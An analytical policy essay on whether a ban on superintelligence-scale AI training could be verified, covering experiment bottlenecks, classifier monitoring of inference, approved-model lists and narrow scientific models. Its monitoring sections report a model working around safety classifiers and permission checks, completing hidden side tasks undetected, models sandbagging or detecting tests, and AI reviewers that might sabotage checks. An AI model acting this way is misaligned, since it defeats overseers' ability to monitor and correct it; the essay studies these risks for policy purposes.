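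Better chips could bring larger gains and would be easier to hide, because a data centre that uses less electricity is less conspicuous. But a model can only design the chips. They must still be manufactured, and the draft would place inspectors at the few factories able to make them. The draft also bans the design research. Scher suggests checking finished chips for unexplained improvements and monitoring the specialised design software, which comes mainly from three companies. A state would need its own advanced chip factory to get around these controls, which it could not build quickly or discreetly.

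### How much research depends on large experiments

The strongest reason to think a ban would still work is that ideas need testing, and small tests can mislead. Scher cites people in the industry who say many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A method might save little computing in a small run and a great deal in a large one, so a researcher limited to small runs would have no reason to pick it out from hundreds of others.

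This also changes how to read Barnett's result. The innovations he studied are the ones that ended up in successful models. Their inventors needed few chips, but other people then confirmed the ideas in much larger runs, and nobody counted the ideas that failed along the way. The draft would not allow those larger runs for a new method, because overseen runs may only use techniques on the whitelist. The largest lawful test of anything new is therefore 10^22 FLOP. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. A method tested only at 10^22 FLOP might have to work at a scale thousands of times larger.

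Researchers disagree about how severe this bottleneck is. Cotra uses a simple model in which progress depends equally on research labour and on the computing available for experiments:

pace = √(labour × computing)

Labour and computing are both measured as multiples of what a company has today. If computing stays the same, labour has to grow fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it. On this basis, Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall progress required AI to speed up research labour four to nine times, and perhaps requires ten times now because the easier ideas are gone.

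The same formula gives a rough idea of what a ban might do. Suppose a company runs its experiments on 100,000 H100s before the ban, then continues in secret on one cluster of sixteen chips, or on a hundred separate clusters of that size. The last column instead assumes that extra labour can't replace missing computing at all.

| Chips for experiments | Research labour | Pace if labour can partly replace computing | Pace if it cannot |
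|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Today's | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 16 | 10 times today's | 4 percent | 0.016 percent |
| 16 | 1,000 times | 40 percent | 0.016 percent |
| 1,600 | 10 times | 40 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 1,600 | 1,000 times | 400 percent | 1.6 percent |

If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, as it does today, an unreported run would match the original strict threshold in about 2.6 years. At 40 percent of that pace it would take 6.4 years, and at 4 percent about 64 years. In the second-to-last column, progress under a ban can range from almost none to faster than before, depending on how much labour the models supply.

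The 400 percent figure is hard to believe, because the formula is meant for modest changes and is applied here to a thousandfold increase in labour. Cotra also stresses that a tenfold speed-up means each researcher works ten times as fast, which helps much more than having ten times as many researchers. Copies of a model working in parallel would partly duplicate one another's work. But the last column probably understates what a violator could do, since more careful thought can often replace an experiment or make a smaller one more informative.

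The evidence from companies is inconclusive. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also applies to a company whose supply of chips is growing. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better data may become available, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI.

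The need for large experiments would probably slow banned research a great deal, at least for methods that can only be shown to work at scale. It would do less to slow work like the half of Barnett's innovations that began on a handful of chips, and almost nothing to slow improvements to the software around a model, which a developer can test by running the model.

### What inference can do without banned training

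The five routes differ in how much they need besides permitted inference. Faster code and chip design are one route but have separate rows in the table because they need different things.

| Route | What inference alone produces | What a stronger AI system would still require |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Ideas, code and analysis | Training runs to test and apply them |
| Training data | The data | A training run, probably a banned one |
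| More computation or better software | A more capable system | Nothing |
| Faster code | The code | Chips to train on, hidden if the run is banned |
| Chip design | The design | An advanced chip factory |
| Small experiments | Plans for experiments and analysis of results | Small permitted runs, then banned ones to confirm the results at scale |

Running an existing model with more computation or better software is the only route that makes an AI system more capable through inference alone, and a ban that leaves inference unrestricted has to accept some of this growth. All the other routes eventually lead to a training run or a factory, where inspectors have a second chance to catch a violator. They would lose that chance if research made training so efficient that a dangerous run could fit on sixteen chips.

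Research results also remain useful if they are not tested immediately. A government could obey every limit on training while its researchers used permitted models to collect thousands of promising but untested methods, stored as text files in an ordinary office. If it later expelled the inspectors, it could resume its research ahead of where the ban had stopped it. A single facility with 100,000 H100s could test one method at the strict threshold in about seven hours, and a hundred in the first month.

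## Can inspectors limit what existing models are used for?

An operator can describe a job truthfully and still break the ban. For example, re-running a sample of jobs would not reveal that someone had used a permitted model to look for cheaper ways to train general-purpose models. The 2025 draft agreement restricts such research but includes no method for inspectors to detect it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways to control inference once models exist that could cause a catastrophe or greatly help someone build a model that could. Inspectors could check prompts and outputs for banned work, or they could allow chips to run only approved, non-dangerous models. Barnett warns that either might be too difficult, and that it would be far cheaper never to train the dangerous models.

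### Reading prompts and answers

AI companies already check conversations for dangerous content using classifiers, small AI models that estimate how likely a text is to concern a forbidden subject. Scher suggests using classifiers to look for restricted research in users' prompts, the models' outputs and any tools the models use. The tools matter because a user might only ask an AI agent to raise a test score, and the nature of the work would then be clear only from the code the agent runs.

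Anthropic has done something similar since June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes classifiers designed to detect attempts to build advanced language models. They cover work on the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, on training across many chips, and on AI chip design. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the original card, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. This estimate does not measure how much AI research the classifiers would miss.

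Better measurements exist for weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check needs very little extra computation because it uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. It passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate check. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. Very few people ask how to build such weapons, so most of these flags were probably false alarms.

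Testers also spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. No single method produced answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, experts working outside the test programme defeated an earlier two-step version of the protection, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A government that wanted to break a ban could spend far more than 1,700 hours trying.

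Detection rates can be very high for a known workaround. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards more than 99 percent of the time. But Anthropic trained that classifier after other researchers reported the method, and it thinks that probably no model can ever be made fully resistant to such workarounds.

Restricted AI research would be harder to recognise than weapons work. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous wherever they appear, while an AI research project consists mostly of ordinary programming and mathematics. A user might ask the model to speed up a slow program, then to compare two graphs. A classifier that screens requests would also have to recognise new methods, although it can learn only from existing examples. It could recognise restricted research more reliably by reading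 a whole project, but the operator would then have to store each user's requests for weeks and link them.

The model itself may also hide what it is doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and some similar incidents made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without being detected.

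### A million false alarms a day

Suppose the AI services in inspected facilities handle a billion requests a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. That makes 1 million false alarms a day. If each took a person five minutes to check, reviewing them all would take about 83,000 hours, a day's work for more than 10,000 reviewers.

Nearly all of this effort would go to false alarms. If 1,000 of the billion requests were restricted research and the classifier caught 99 percent of them, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

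| Share of requests flagged | Where the figure comes from | Alarms per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent | Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers | 3.8 million |
| 0.1 percent | The example above | 1 million |
| 0.05 percent | The newer system tested by Cunningham and colleagues | 500,000 |
| 0.03 percent | Anthropic's estimate for its AI-development safeguard | 300,000 |

A second automated check could reduce the number of false alarms that people must review. If it cleared 99 of every 100, 10,000 a day would remain, which about 100 people could review. It might do worse in practice, because a second classifier is likely to misclassify the same requests as the first.

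Inspectors could also wait until the same user had set off several alarms, but some users would cause many more false alarms than others. An engineer who trains fraud-detection models for a bank might set them off all week, while a divorce lawyer might never cause one. Ten alarms in a single day would therefore be weaker evidence of prohibited use than if false alarms occurred at random, in which case a user who sent 100 requests a day would cause one every ten days on average.

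Scher thinks companies that already run classifiers could easily add AI research to the list of forbidden subjects. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers had been run on all the traffic would be much harder. If the operator had committed to a log of all its traffic, inspectors could re-run the classifier on a random sample, much as they would with declared jobs.

### Allowing only approved models

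If the chips could run only models incapable of restricted research, inspectors would not need to read anything. A list of approved models could identify each one by the hash of its weights. The inspectors' trusted server could check a model's hash against the list before letting its weights through.

In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor sealed beside each AI chip could enforce limits on what existing models are used for. A developer could also encrypt a model so that only particular chips could decrypt it, and only with its safeguards in place. Inspectors would then know that an approved model was running without seeing what users asked it.

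Today's chips cannot easily prove which model they are running, partly because much of their hardware and software is proprietary. Scher compares approved-model lists to digital rights management, which is meant to stop people from copying films and music but has a poor record. Customers own the machines that play the films, so they have plenty of time to attack the protection. A data centre's operator would be in a similar position unless inspectors guarded the machines.

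A list of approved hashes would also catch harmless changes. If a hospital trained a chatbot on its discharge letters, which the 2025 draft allows without permission, the chatbot's hash would change. The inspectorate would then have to approve the new version before the hospital could use it. A list of banned hashes would avoid this delay, but changing a single weight would get around it.

The inspectorate would also need grounds for approving a model. Scher considers four: the model fails tests of research ability, its developer filtered the training data, its developer removed the ability after training, or the model has learned to refuse. He finds that all four have significant problems, though they may add some protection.

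A low test score shows only what a model did with the instructions, software and time that the testers gave it. A program like Locus can raise the score without changing the weights, so testers cannot establish a firm upper limit on a model's ability. Models are also getting better at noticing that they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. An operator who wanted a model on the list might train it to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust to this as a very difficult open problem.

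Filtering would keep material useful for AI research out of the training data. Scher, for example, suggests capping code at 5 percent of the data and requiring models to score low on research tests. This could help with new models, but existing models have already learned from large amounts of code. AI research also draws on general mathematics, statistics and programming, so a filter that removed the ability to do it might leave a model with little commercial value.

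Unlearning is further training meant to remove a skill from a finished model. The model may stop showing the skill in tests but recover it after a little more training. A model trained to refuse to use a skill still has it, so the protection fails if a user finds a request that the model does not refuse.

### Limits by model, user, application or amount

An agreement could instead allow only models from before a certain date, so that users would get a worse service rather than none. But going back one generation would not be enough, because the older model might still be able to do AI research. When Anthropic revised its AI-development safeguard, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used as an automated researcher. The cut-off might have to be August 2025, when Scher and colleagues made their original judgement about inference, and programmers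 would then lose more than a year of progress. Better software could also make the older models more useful for research. A limit on model size would have a similar weakness, because better training methods make small models more capable.

Inspectors could also reserve the strongest models for vetted users. Anthropic offers the same weights to everyone as Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations as Mythos 5.1. Under a ban, inspectors could license hospitals or AI safety researchers in the same way. Students, freelance programmers and small companies would probably find it hardest to get a licence. Checking identities is also difficult. When the American government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

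Vetting might also approve the wrong people, because the people with the best reasons to use a strong model for AI work are often the most able to do restricted research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, made a related objection to Anthropic's safeguard. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access. A ban would have to restrict developers' own staff at least as tightly as their customers.

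A third option is to replace general chatbots with fixed applications. A translation service could accept a document and return only a translation, and a hospital program could accept a patient's record and return only a summary. Inspectors could check the software once, without reading any documents or records. This would suit many businesses, but it would end chatbots that answer any question. It would also work poorly for programming assistants, because people use them to write new software. The underlying model would keep its general abilities, so the restriction would depend on how well the software around it limits its use.

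A cap on computation would let people ask anything but limit how much work a model could do for them. If each of Chen and colleagues' five AI researchers wrote 50 tokens a second for 48 hours, together they would produce about 43 million tokens. Under a cap of 1 million tokens per user per day, one person would need about 43 days to get that many.

Someone who only chats would hardly ever use a million tokens (about 750,000 words) in a day, but a programmer running two AI agents at that speed would use that many in less than three hours. The cap would also work only if users could be identified, since 43 people, or one person with 43 accounts, could do the same work in a day. The cap would be easier to enforce if dangerous research needed very large amounts of inference. Barnett points out that such research might be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

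### What a broad filter would cost programmers

A cautious filter can block a lot of legitimate work, as Anthropic's experience with biology shows. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not separate harmless requests from dangerous ones precisely enough. Two months later, it reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Users could then ask about laboratory results and symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model still could not be used for professional drug development.

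The filter was broad because medical research and weapons research can involve the same steps. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

Programming is similarly ambiguous. An engineer who speeds up an aircraft simulation may rewrite the routine that multiplies matrices, and the same kind of routine takes up much of AI training time. A shop that trains a model to predict its sales uses many of the same methods as a language-model developer. Even the narrower change to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 made it flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If inspectors blocked everything that resembled AI research, as Anthropic at first did with biology, they would disrupt one of the most valuable uses of existing models.

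They could accept a narrower filter and miss more of the restricted research. They could also let specialists apply for exemptions, but a programmer often cannot tell in advance which tasks the filter will flag. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model would at least let the programmer continue, if that model could do the task.

### Privacy and political abuse

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, legal problems and political opinions. Under content monitoring, a program would screen these conversations for an inspectorate overseen by the United States and China. Developers could retrain the program to look for something else, such as plans for a protest. If the agreement also required vetting each user or capping their usage, the operator would know who wrote every request.

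Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate information and power.

The usual reply is that an automated check could run inside the facility, report only violations, discard everything it did not flag and call in a human reviewer only when necessary. Scher and colleagues likewise want the inspectorate to see only the information it needs. As a further safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

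This would prevent inspectors from casually reading private conversations, but people would still read some innocent requests that the check reported as violations by mistake.

Preventing abuse also conflicts with preventing evasion. The public would need to know the classifier's rules to be sure that nobody had added political topics, but people who know the rules can look for gaps in them. Anthropic faced this problem with its AI-development safeguard. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the first version limited Fable 5's help without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that one AI researcher called the plan "appalling".

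Anthropic reversed the decision within days. It explained, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false alarms, while visible ones have to withstand users who probe them for weaknesses. An international inspectorate would also have to choose between hidden and visible safeguards. It could let American and Chinese experts examine the rules in confidence, which would stop either government from secretly adding a topic but would not stop the two from agreeing to add one.

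Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An agreement could therefore leave short conversations unread and apply classifiers only to long jobs in which AI agents write and run code. This would keep most conversations private and let inspectors concentrate on the jobs most likely to contain serious research. A researcher could still collect ideas one short conversation at a time, but would have to do much more of the work without AI.

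### Chips outside inspected facilities

These measures apply only to declared chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, and the 2025 draft allows clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory outside inspected facilities. Sixteen H100s have that much memory in total, so they could hold such a model with no inspector present. Even at 100 tokens a second per chip, a hundredth of the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed for DeepSeek-R1, the sixteen chips could generate 32 streams of text at once, each at 50 tokens a second.

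To close this gap, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster able to run a dangerous model, and nobody has a reliable way to find them all. Content monitoring and approved-model lists would therefore work best for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and run the models in large data centres. This advantage would disappear if someone stole the weights, and Scher doubts that companies could protect them from a well-resourced government. Even if the owner of a dangerous model deleted it, they could not prove to other countries that no copies remained.

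## Could narrow scientific models still be trained?

A narrow model does one kind of work, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shape of a protein. Training one is easier to defend than any other new training a ban might allow, because a model trained only on protein data cannot write software or design its successor. The 2025 draft agreement encourages such research as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft does not define a narrow model, so inspectors would need their own way of recognising one.

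### Recognising a narrow model

Inspectors could start with the training data. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, was trained on the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins, and it cannot hold a conversation. But the data are a poor guide when a developer builds a narrow model from a general one, because an inspector who saw only the later training data would miss everything the model had learned from ordinary text. According to OpenAI's announcement of its protein model GPT-4b micro, quoted in Hacker News' *Accelerating life sciences research*, the company started from a scaled-down GPT-4o to take advantage of its existing knowledge.

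Outputs are easier to check. A weather model produces maps of wind and temperature, and nobody can ask it for a training program. But software can make a general chatbot return only a number without narrowing the model, as in the fixed applications described earlier. Some narrow outputs also have very broad uses. For example, a model that writes only computer code could do a lot of AI research.

A third test is how many different tasks the model can do, but that depends on how people count them. Evo, which was trained on the DNA of bacteria and other microbes, can complete a partial gene. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers also use it to generate new genes with related functions by giving it the DNA around a known gene. A biologist might count these uses as a wide range of tasks and a software engineer as one.

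The European Union has already run into this problem. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ESM3 qualifies. One passage of the Act suggests that a billion weights and a large amount of training data may be enough, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights. The European Commission's later guidelines instead use the criteria of more than 10^23 FLOP of training and an ability to generate language, and they list models of weather and physical systems as out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 escapes meaningful regulation.

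They consider this a mistake because of the biological risks. For a ban on superintelligence, though, the language criterion would often classify models correctly, since a model without language is unlikely to be much use for AI research. It would work less well for a model trained to act in games or simulated worlds, which might learn to plan without language.

Combining the tests would be safer. A model would count as narrow if its developer trained it from scratch on data from one field, if its outputs had little use elsewhere, and if it still failed at tasks from other fields after a modest amount of extra training. GPT-4b micro, a protein model, would not qualify because it was made by further training GPT-4o. The draft would treat that training as post-training of an older model, which has the lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

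### Where existing models would fall

The size of a training run does not show whether a model is narrow. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-8B, a general language model, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than the largest ESM3 model but less than the DNA model Evo 2. But size determines which of the draft's rules would apply to training a similar model after the agreement took effect.

The table covers ten models. For those that work like language models, it uses the rule of six operations per weight per token, counting one amino acid or one letter of DNA as a token. For the others, it multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, and assumes 40 percent utilisation.

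| Model and purpose | Basis of the estimate | Training (FLOP) | Rule for a similar new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, small version (proteins) | 150 million weights | 10^21 | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | 128 TPU cores for 11 days | 3 × 10^21 | Free |
| AIFS (weather) | 64 A100s for a week | 5 × 10^21 | Free |
| ProtBERT (proteins) | Published total | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| GraphCast (weather) | 32 TPUs for four weeks | 8.5 × 10^21 | Free, but near the limit |
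| GAIA-1, main part (driving video) | 64 A100s for 15 days | 10^22 | On the threshold |
| Evo (DNA) | 7 billion weights, 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^22 | Approval |
| AlphaFold 3 (shapes of proteins and other molecules) | 256 A100s for 20 days | 5.5 × 10^22 | Approval |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | Published total | 1.07 × 10^24 | Carve-out |
| Evo 2, largest version (DNA) | 40 billion weights, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | Carve-out |

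*ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives the figures for ESM2 and ProtBERT. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* gives the size of Evo's training data, and *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* gives the size of Evo 2's. AIFS belongs to ECMWF, the European weather centre. Wayve, a British company, built GAIA-1 to simulate what a car's cameras would see. Companies rarely publish training totals for the models that steer real cars.

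A model near a threshold could fall on either side of it, depending on how its training compute is estimated. If GraphCast's chips had run at full speed, its training would have used 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and a similar run would need approval. A developer who wanted to avoid the paperwork would have a reason to choose a low estimate.

The 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP that Qureshi and colleagues give as the total for the smallest version of ESM3 almost certainly belongs to the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion weights and, they write, trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the rule of thumb would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For the largest version, which has 98 billion weights, the published total corresponds to about 2.4 passes through the same data, which is plausible. NVIDIA also describes the largest version as using roughly 25 times the computing of ESM2. The largest ESM3 would therefore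 need a carve-out, while the smallest could probably go ahead without permission.

EvolutionaryScale could have stayed below the strict threshold by using about 7 percent less compute to train its largest model, while the developers of Evo 2 would have had to cut their run by more than half. Most biologists would never come near the limit. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models, mostly from universities, with known training compute ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. About a fifth of the models are adaptations of an existing one, and 58 of those build on ESM2. Post-training at this scale would usually fall within the free band.

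More computing may not help much in any case. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than computing does. In *C3P* (2026), a DNA model with 149 million weights did about as well as a 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 at finding bacterial genes that are regulated together.

Protein models are a partial exception. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger protein models trained on more data improved predictably, but warns that computer tests of such models are often a poor guide to their practical value. Biohub, the research organisation that acquired EvolutionaryScale, released a new family of protein models in 2026. Latent Space's *ESM* describes the same predictable gains from more computing in the earlier models. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train the largest protein and DNA language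 models grew 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a series of models starting at the monitored threshold would reach the strict threshold in about three and a half years.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a Danish institute wants to train a protein model that can design enzymes to break down plastic. The model would have 80 billion weights and train on a total of 3 trillion tokens, over several passes through public databases. Training it would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the institute would need an exemption.

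Enzymes for recycling are not among the draft's examples of carve-outs, so the head of the inspectorate would have to judge the work safe, and either the United States or China could veto that decision. The draft does not explicitly exempt carved-out work from the whitelist or from approval by both countries' inspectors, so the institute would probably still have to meet both requirements.

It first submits its training code. Inspectors look for the model's architecture and its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Scher suggests that an AI could review the code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. He notes that inspectors would have to confirm that the AI reviewed the same code that ran. They would also have to trust the AI, though someone could trick it or it might sabotage the check. Even a perfect review would not show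 whether the model is narrow, because the same transformer code can learn from proteins or from English.

The inspectors therefore have to examine the data. Proteins are a relatively easy case, because their sequences mostly use 20 letters and inspectors can compare samples with public databases. If 1 percent of the data were disguised text, inspectors who checked 300 equal pieces at random would have about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one piece of text, though they would still have to recognise it. One percent of this dataset is 30 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-8B, so that much hidden text would be unlikely to produce a strong general model.

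Sequences that match nothing in the databases would take more work to check. They might come from a company's own experiments or from another AI model. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the institute trained on the data it showed them, and Scher says the methods for proving this need more research. In other fields, the data are harder to judge. A medical model may have to read doctors' notes, and a driving model learns from video full of people, shops and road signs.

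Inspectors would next check whether the institute's technique is on the whitelist. An ordinary transformer presumably would be, but the institute might prefer a new variant of Evo 2's architecture, which can handle DNA sequences up to a million letters long. The inspectorate would then have to guess whether the variant could also improve language models, and Scher calls the later effects of research inherently difficult to predict. The check would still be useful against a secret laboratory that had found a better training method on hidden chips, because the laboratory could not use the method in a large inspected facility without showing inspectors the code.

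During the run, inspectors could test copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, to see whether it was improving at predicting proteins but not text. Standard reasoning tests would be useless because the model outputs amino acid sequences. Inspectors could miss an ability they had not thought to test for, or one that appeared between checkpoints. The draft also lets the inspectorate approve a set of small modifications in advance, which the institute would report only when it made them.

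The draft also provides for tests of finished models. Unexpectedly strong results might suggest that somebody had used restricted research, but Scher considers them a reason to investigate further, not proof. The tests also cannot show what other people will do with the weights. Anyone with a copy of the 80-billion-weight protein model could train it on about 20 billion tokens of text without reaching the monitored threshold. The draft does not require inspectors to try this before approving the model's release, but they could, and they could give an untrained model of the same design the same training for comparison. If the protein model learned language no faster, its earlier training had probably given it little general ability.

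### Can narrow methods improve general AI?

Work on a harmless model can still produce a dangerous method. Developers first used the transformer for translation and later for chatbots. Researchers at Microsoft introduced residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a model, for image recognition in 2015, and today's language models depend on them. OpenAI tested a reinforcement learning method called PPO on simulated robots and video games in 2017, then used it to train the first version of ChatGPT.

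Biology models have mostly borrowed methods from language models, rather than the reverse. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes how an early ESM model copied the design of BERT, a language model from Google. ESM's developers hid some of the amino acids in 250 million protein sequences and trained the model to fill them in, much as BERT learned to fill in missing words. When biologists use methods that language-model developers already have, they give those developers nothing new.

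Other methods do not transfer to other fields because they rely on facts about their own subject. AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in a protein. If one amino acid is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, then the first and third cannot be far apart. An operation called triangle multiplication updates each pair's entry using the other pairs with which it forms a triangle. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) builds a model around this operation. Sentences have no such geometry, so the operation has no obvious use in a chatbot. But the paper's model is trained with Adam, an optimiser that language-model developers also use, and a better optimiser could help both kinds of model.

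*Transformer models in genomics* gives another example, a DNA model called Caduceus. Researchers adapted it from Mamba, a general architecture for long sequences. Mamba reads in one direction, but DNA carries information in both directions and on two strands. The changes that deal with the two strands would be of little use for English.

Methods for handling long sequences are more likely to spread to general models. In a standard transformer, the computing needed grows with the square of the sequence's length, so a sequence ten times as long takes about 100 times as much. During Evo's training, it grew almost in proportion to length, so the same sequence would take about ten times as much. Software projects and long documents are long sequences too, so a further improvement made for DNA could also reduce the computing that general models need.

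Training software carries over to language models even more easily. *BioNeMo Framework* (2024) describes a software library that trained ESM2 faster than a common general-purpose alternative did. ESM2 is a transformer, so some of the same improvements might speed up a language model.

Reviewers could therefore ask what a new method relies on. A method that relies on the geometry of molecules can probably go on the whitelist quickly. One that reduces the computation needed to process any long sequence deserves more caution, even if its inventors care only about DNA. Reviewers applying this rule might still have approved the transformer.

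The inspectorate could also approve a method for only one kind of data. The Danish institute could then use a new architecture for proteins but not for text. This would protect more science than a single list for everyone. But the whitelist controls only what inspected chips run, so anybody could still read about the method in a journal and try it on a small private cluster. The draft would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries of restricted methods. A biologist who noticed that a DNA architecture also cut the cost of training chatbots might have to keep the finding secret.

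This would harm science, because researchers check and build on each other's methods by publishing them. The whitelist itself would do less harm than it first appears to, since it does not cover runs below the monitored threshold. AlphaFold 2's training run fell below that threshold, and a similarly original model's could too. Delays would mainly affect teams that wanted to combine a new method with a large run.

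### Dangers within biology

A narrow model can be dangerous in its own field without bringing superintelligence closer. Tools that help design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen or a toxin. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective, and other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

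Few of these tools have safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2 percent of the models it catalogued, compared with 95 percent of the leading general language models. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left some dangerous sequences out of the training data, but Epoch AI points out that anyone with a model's weights can train it on the missing data and recover the ability.

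A superintelligence ban would do little about dangerous biological models. Inspectors could perhaps pause a run because of dangerous biological abilities, but they would see only runs above the monitored threshold. Epoch AI suspects that computing power matters even less for these abilities than for biology in general, so a small model that nobody has to report could be a bigger concern than Evo 2. An exemption for medicine could make things slightly worse if inspectors approved a hazardous biological model because it showed no signs of general intelligence.

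Governments could set separate rules for biological models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes a since-revoked US order that required reports on biological sequence models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a lower threshold than for other models. Of the models in the table, only the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 exceed it. Restrictions on who may download a model or order synthetic DNA would also cover smaller models, and would not depend on the ban.

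### Could general models do the work instead?

If existing general models could do the work of narrow ones, a ban could restrict new training with less harm to science. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can design proteins using only reasoning and code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, some of which matter in medicine. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make.

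The company Onava tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9 percent, attached to their targets. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different sets of targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

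A second experiment gave better results. The models rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibody fragments, and 70 percent of the 182 new versions still bound to their targets. The task was easier because the original fragments already worked.

In OpenAI's computer tests, an unreleased internal model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time at building a protein around a required feature, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent, compared with 50 percent for the specialised DiffDock-L. But OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's main task. They may also have memorised some of the test answers. Attachment is only an early step towards a drug, which must also be stable, safe and effective.

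General models can also help scientists build narrow ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. A laboratory without its own specialists could use a permitted general model to write the code for a narrow one, then lawfully train the narrow model below the monitored threshold.

Narrow training would remain useful even if general models kept their lead in some of these tasks. Under a ban, GPT-6.2 would stay roughly as it is, apart from limited post-training, while laboratories would keep producing new measurements. Retraining a small model on those measurements takes far less computing than changing a large one.

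Relying on general models would also make the ban harder to enforce. A model that can reason about proteins and write the code to design them may also be able to design training algorithms, which a protein model cannot do. If inspectors restricted GPT-6.2 for that reason, biologists would lose its help with protein design and need narrow models more than they do now.

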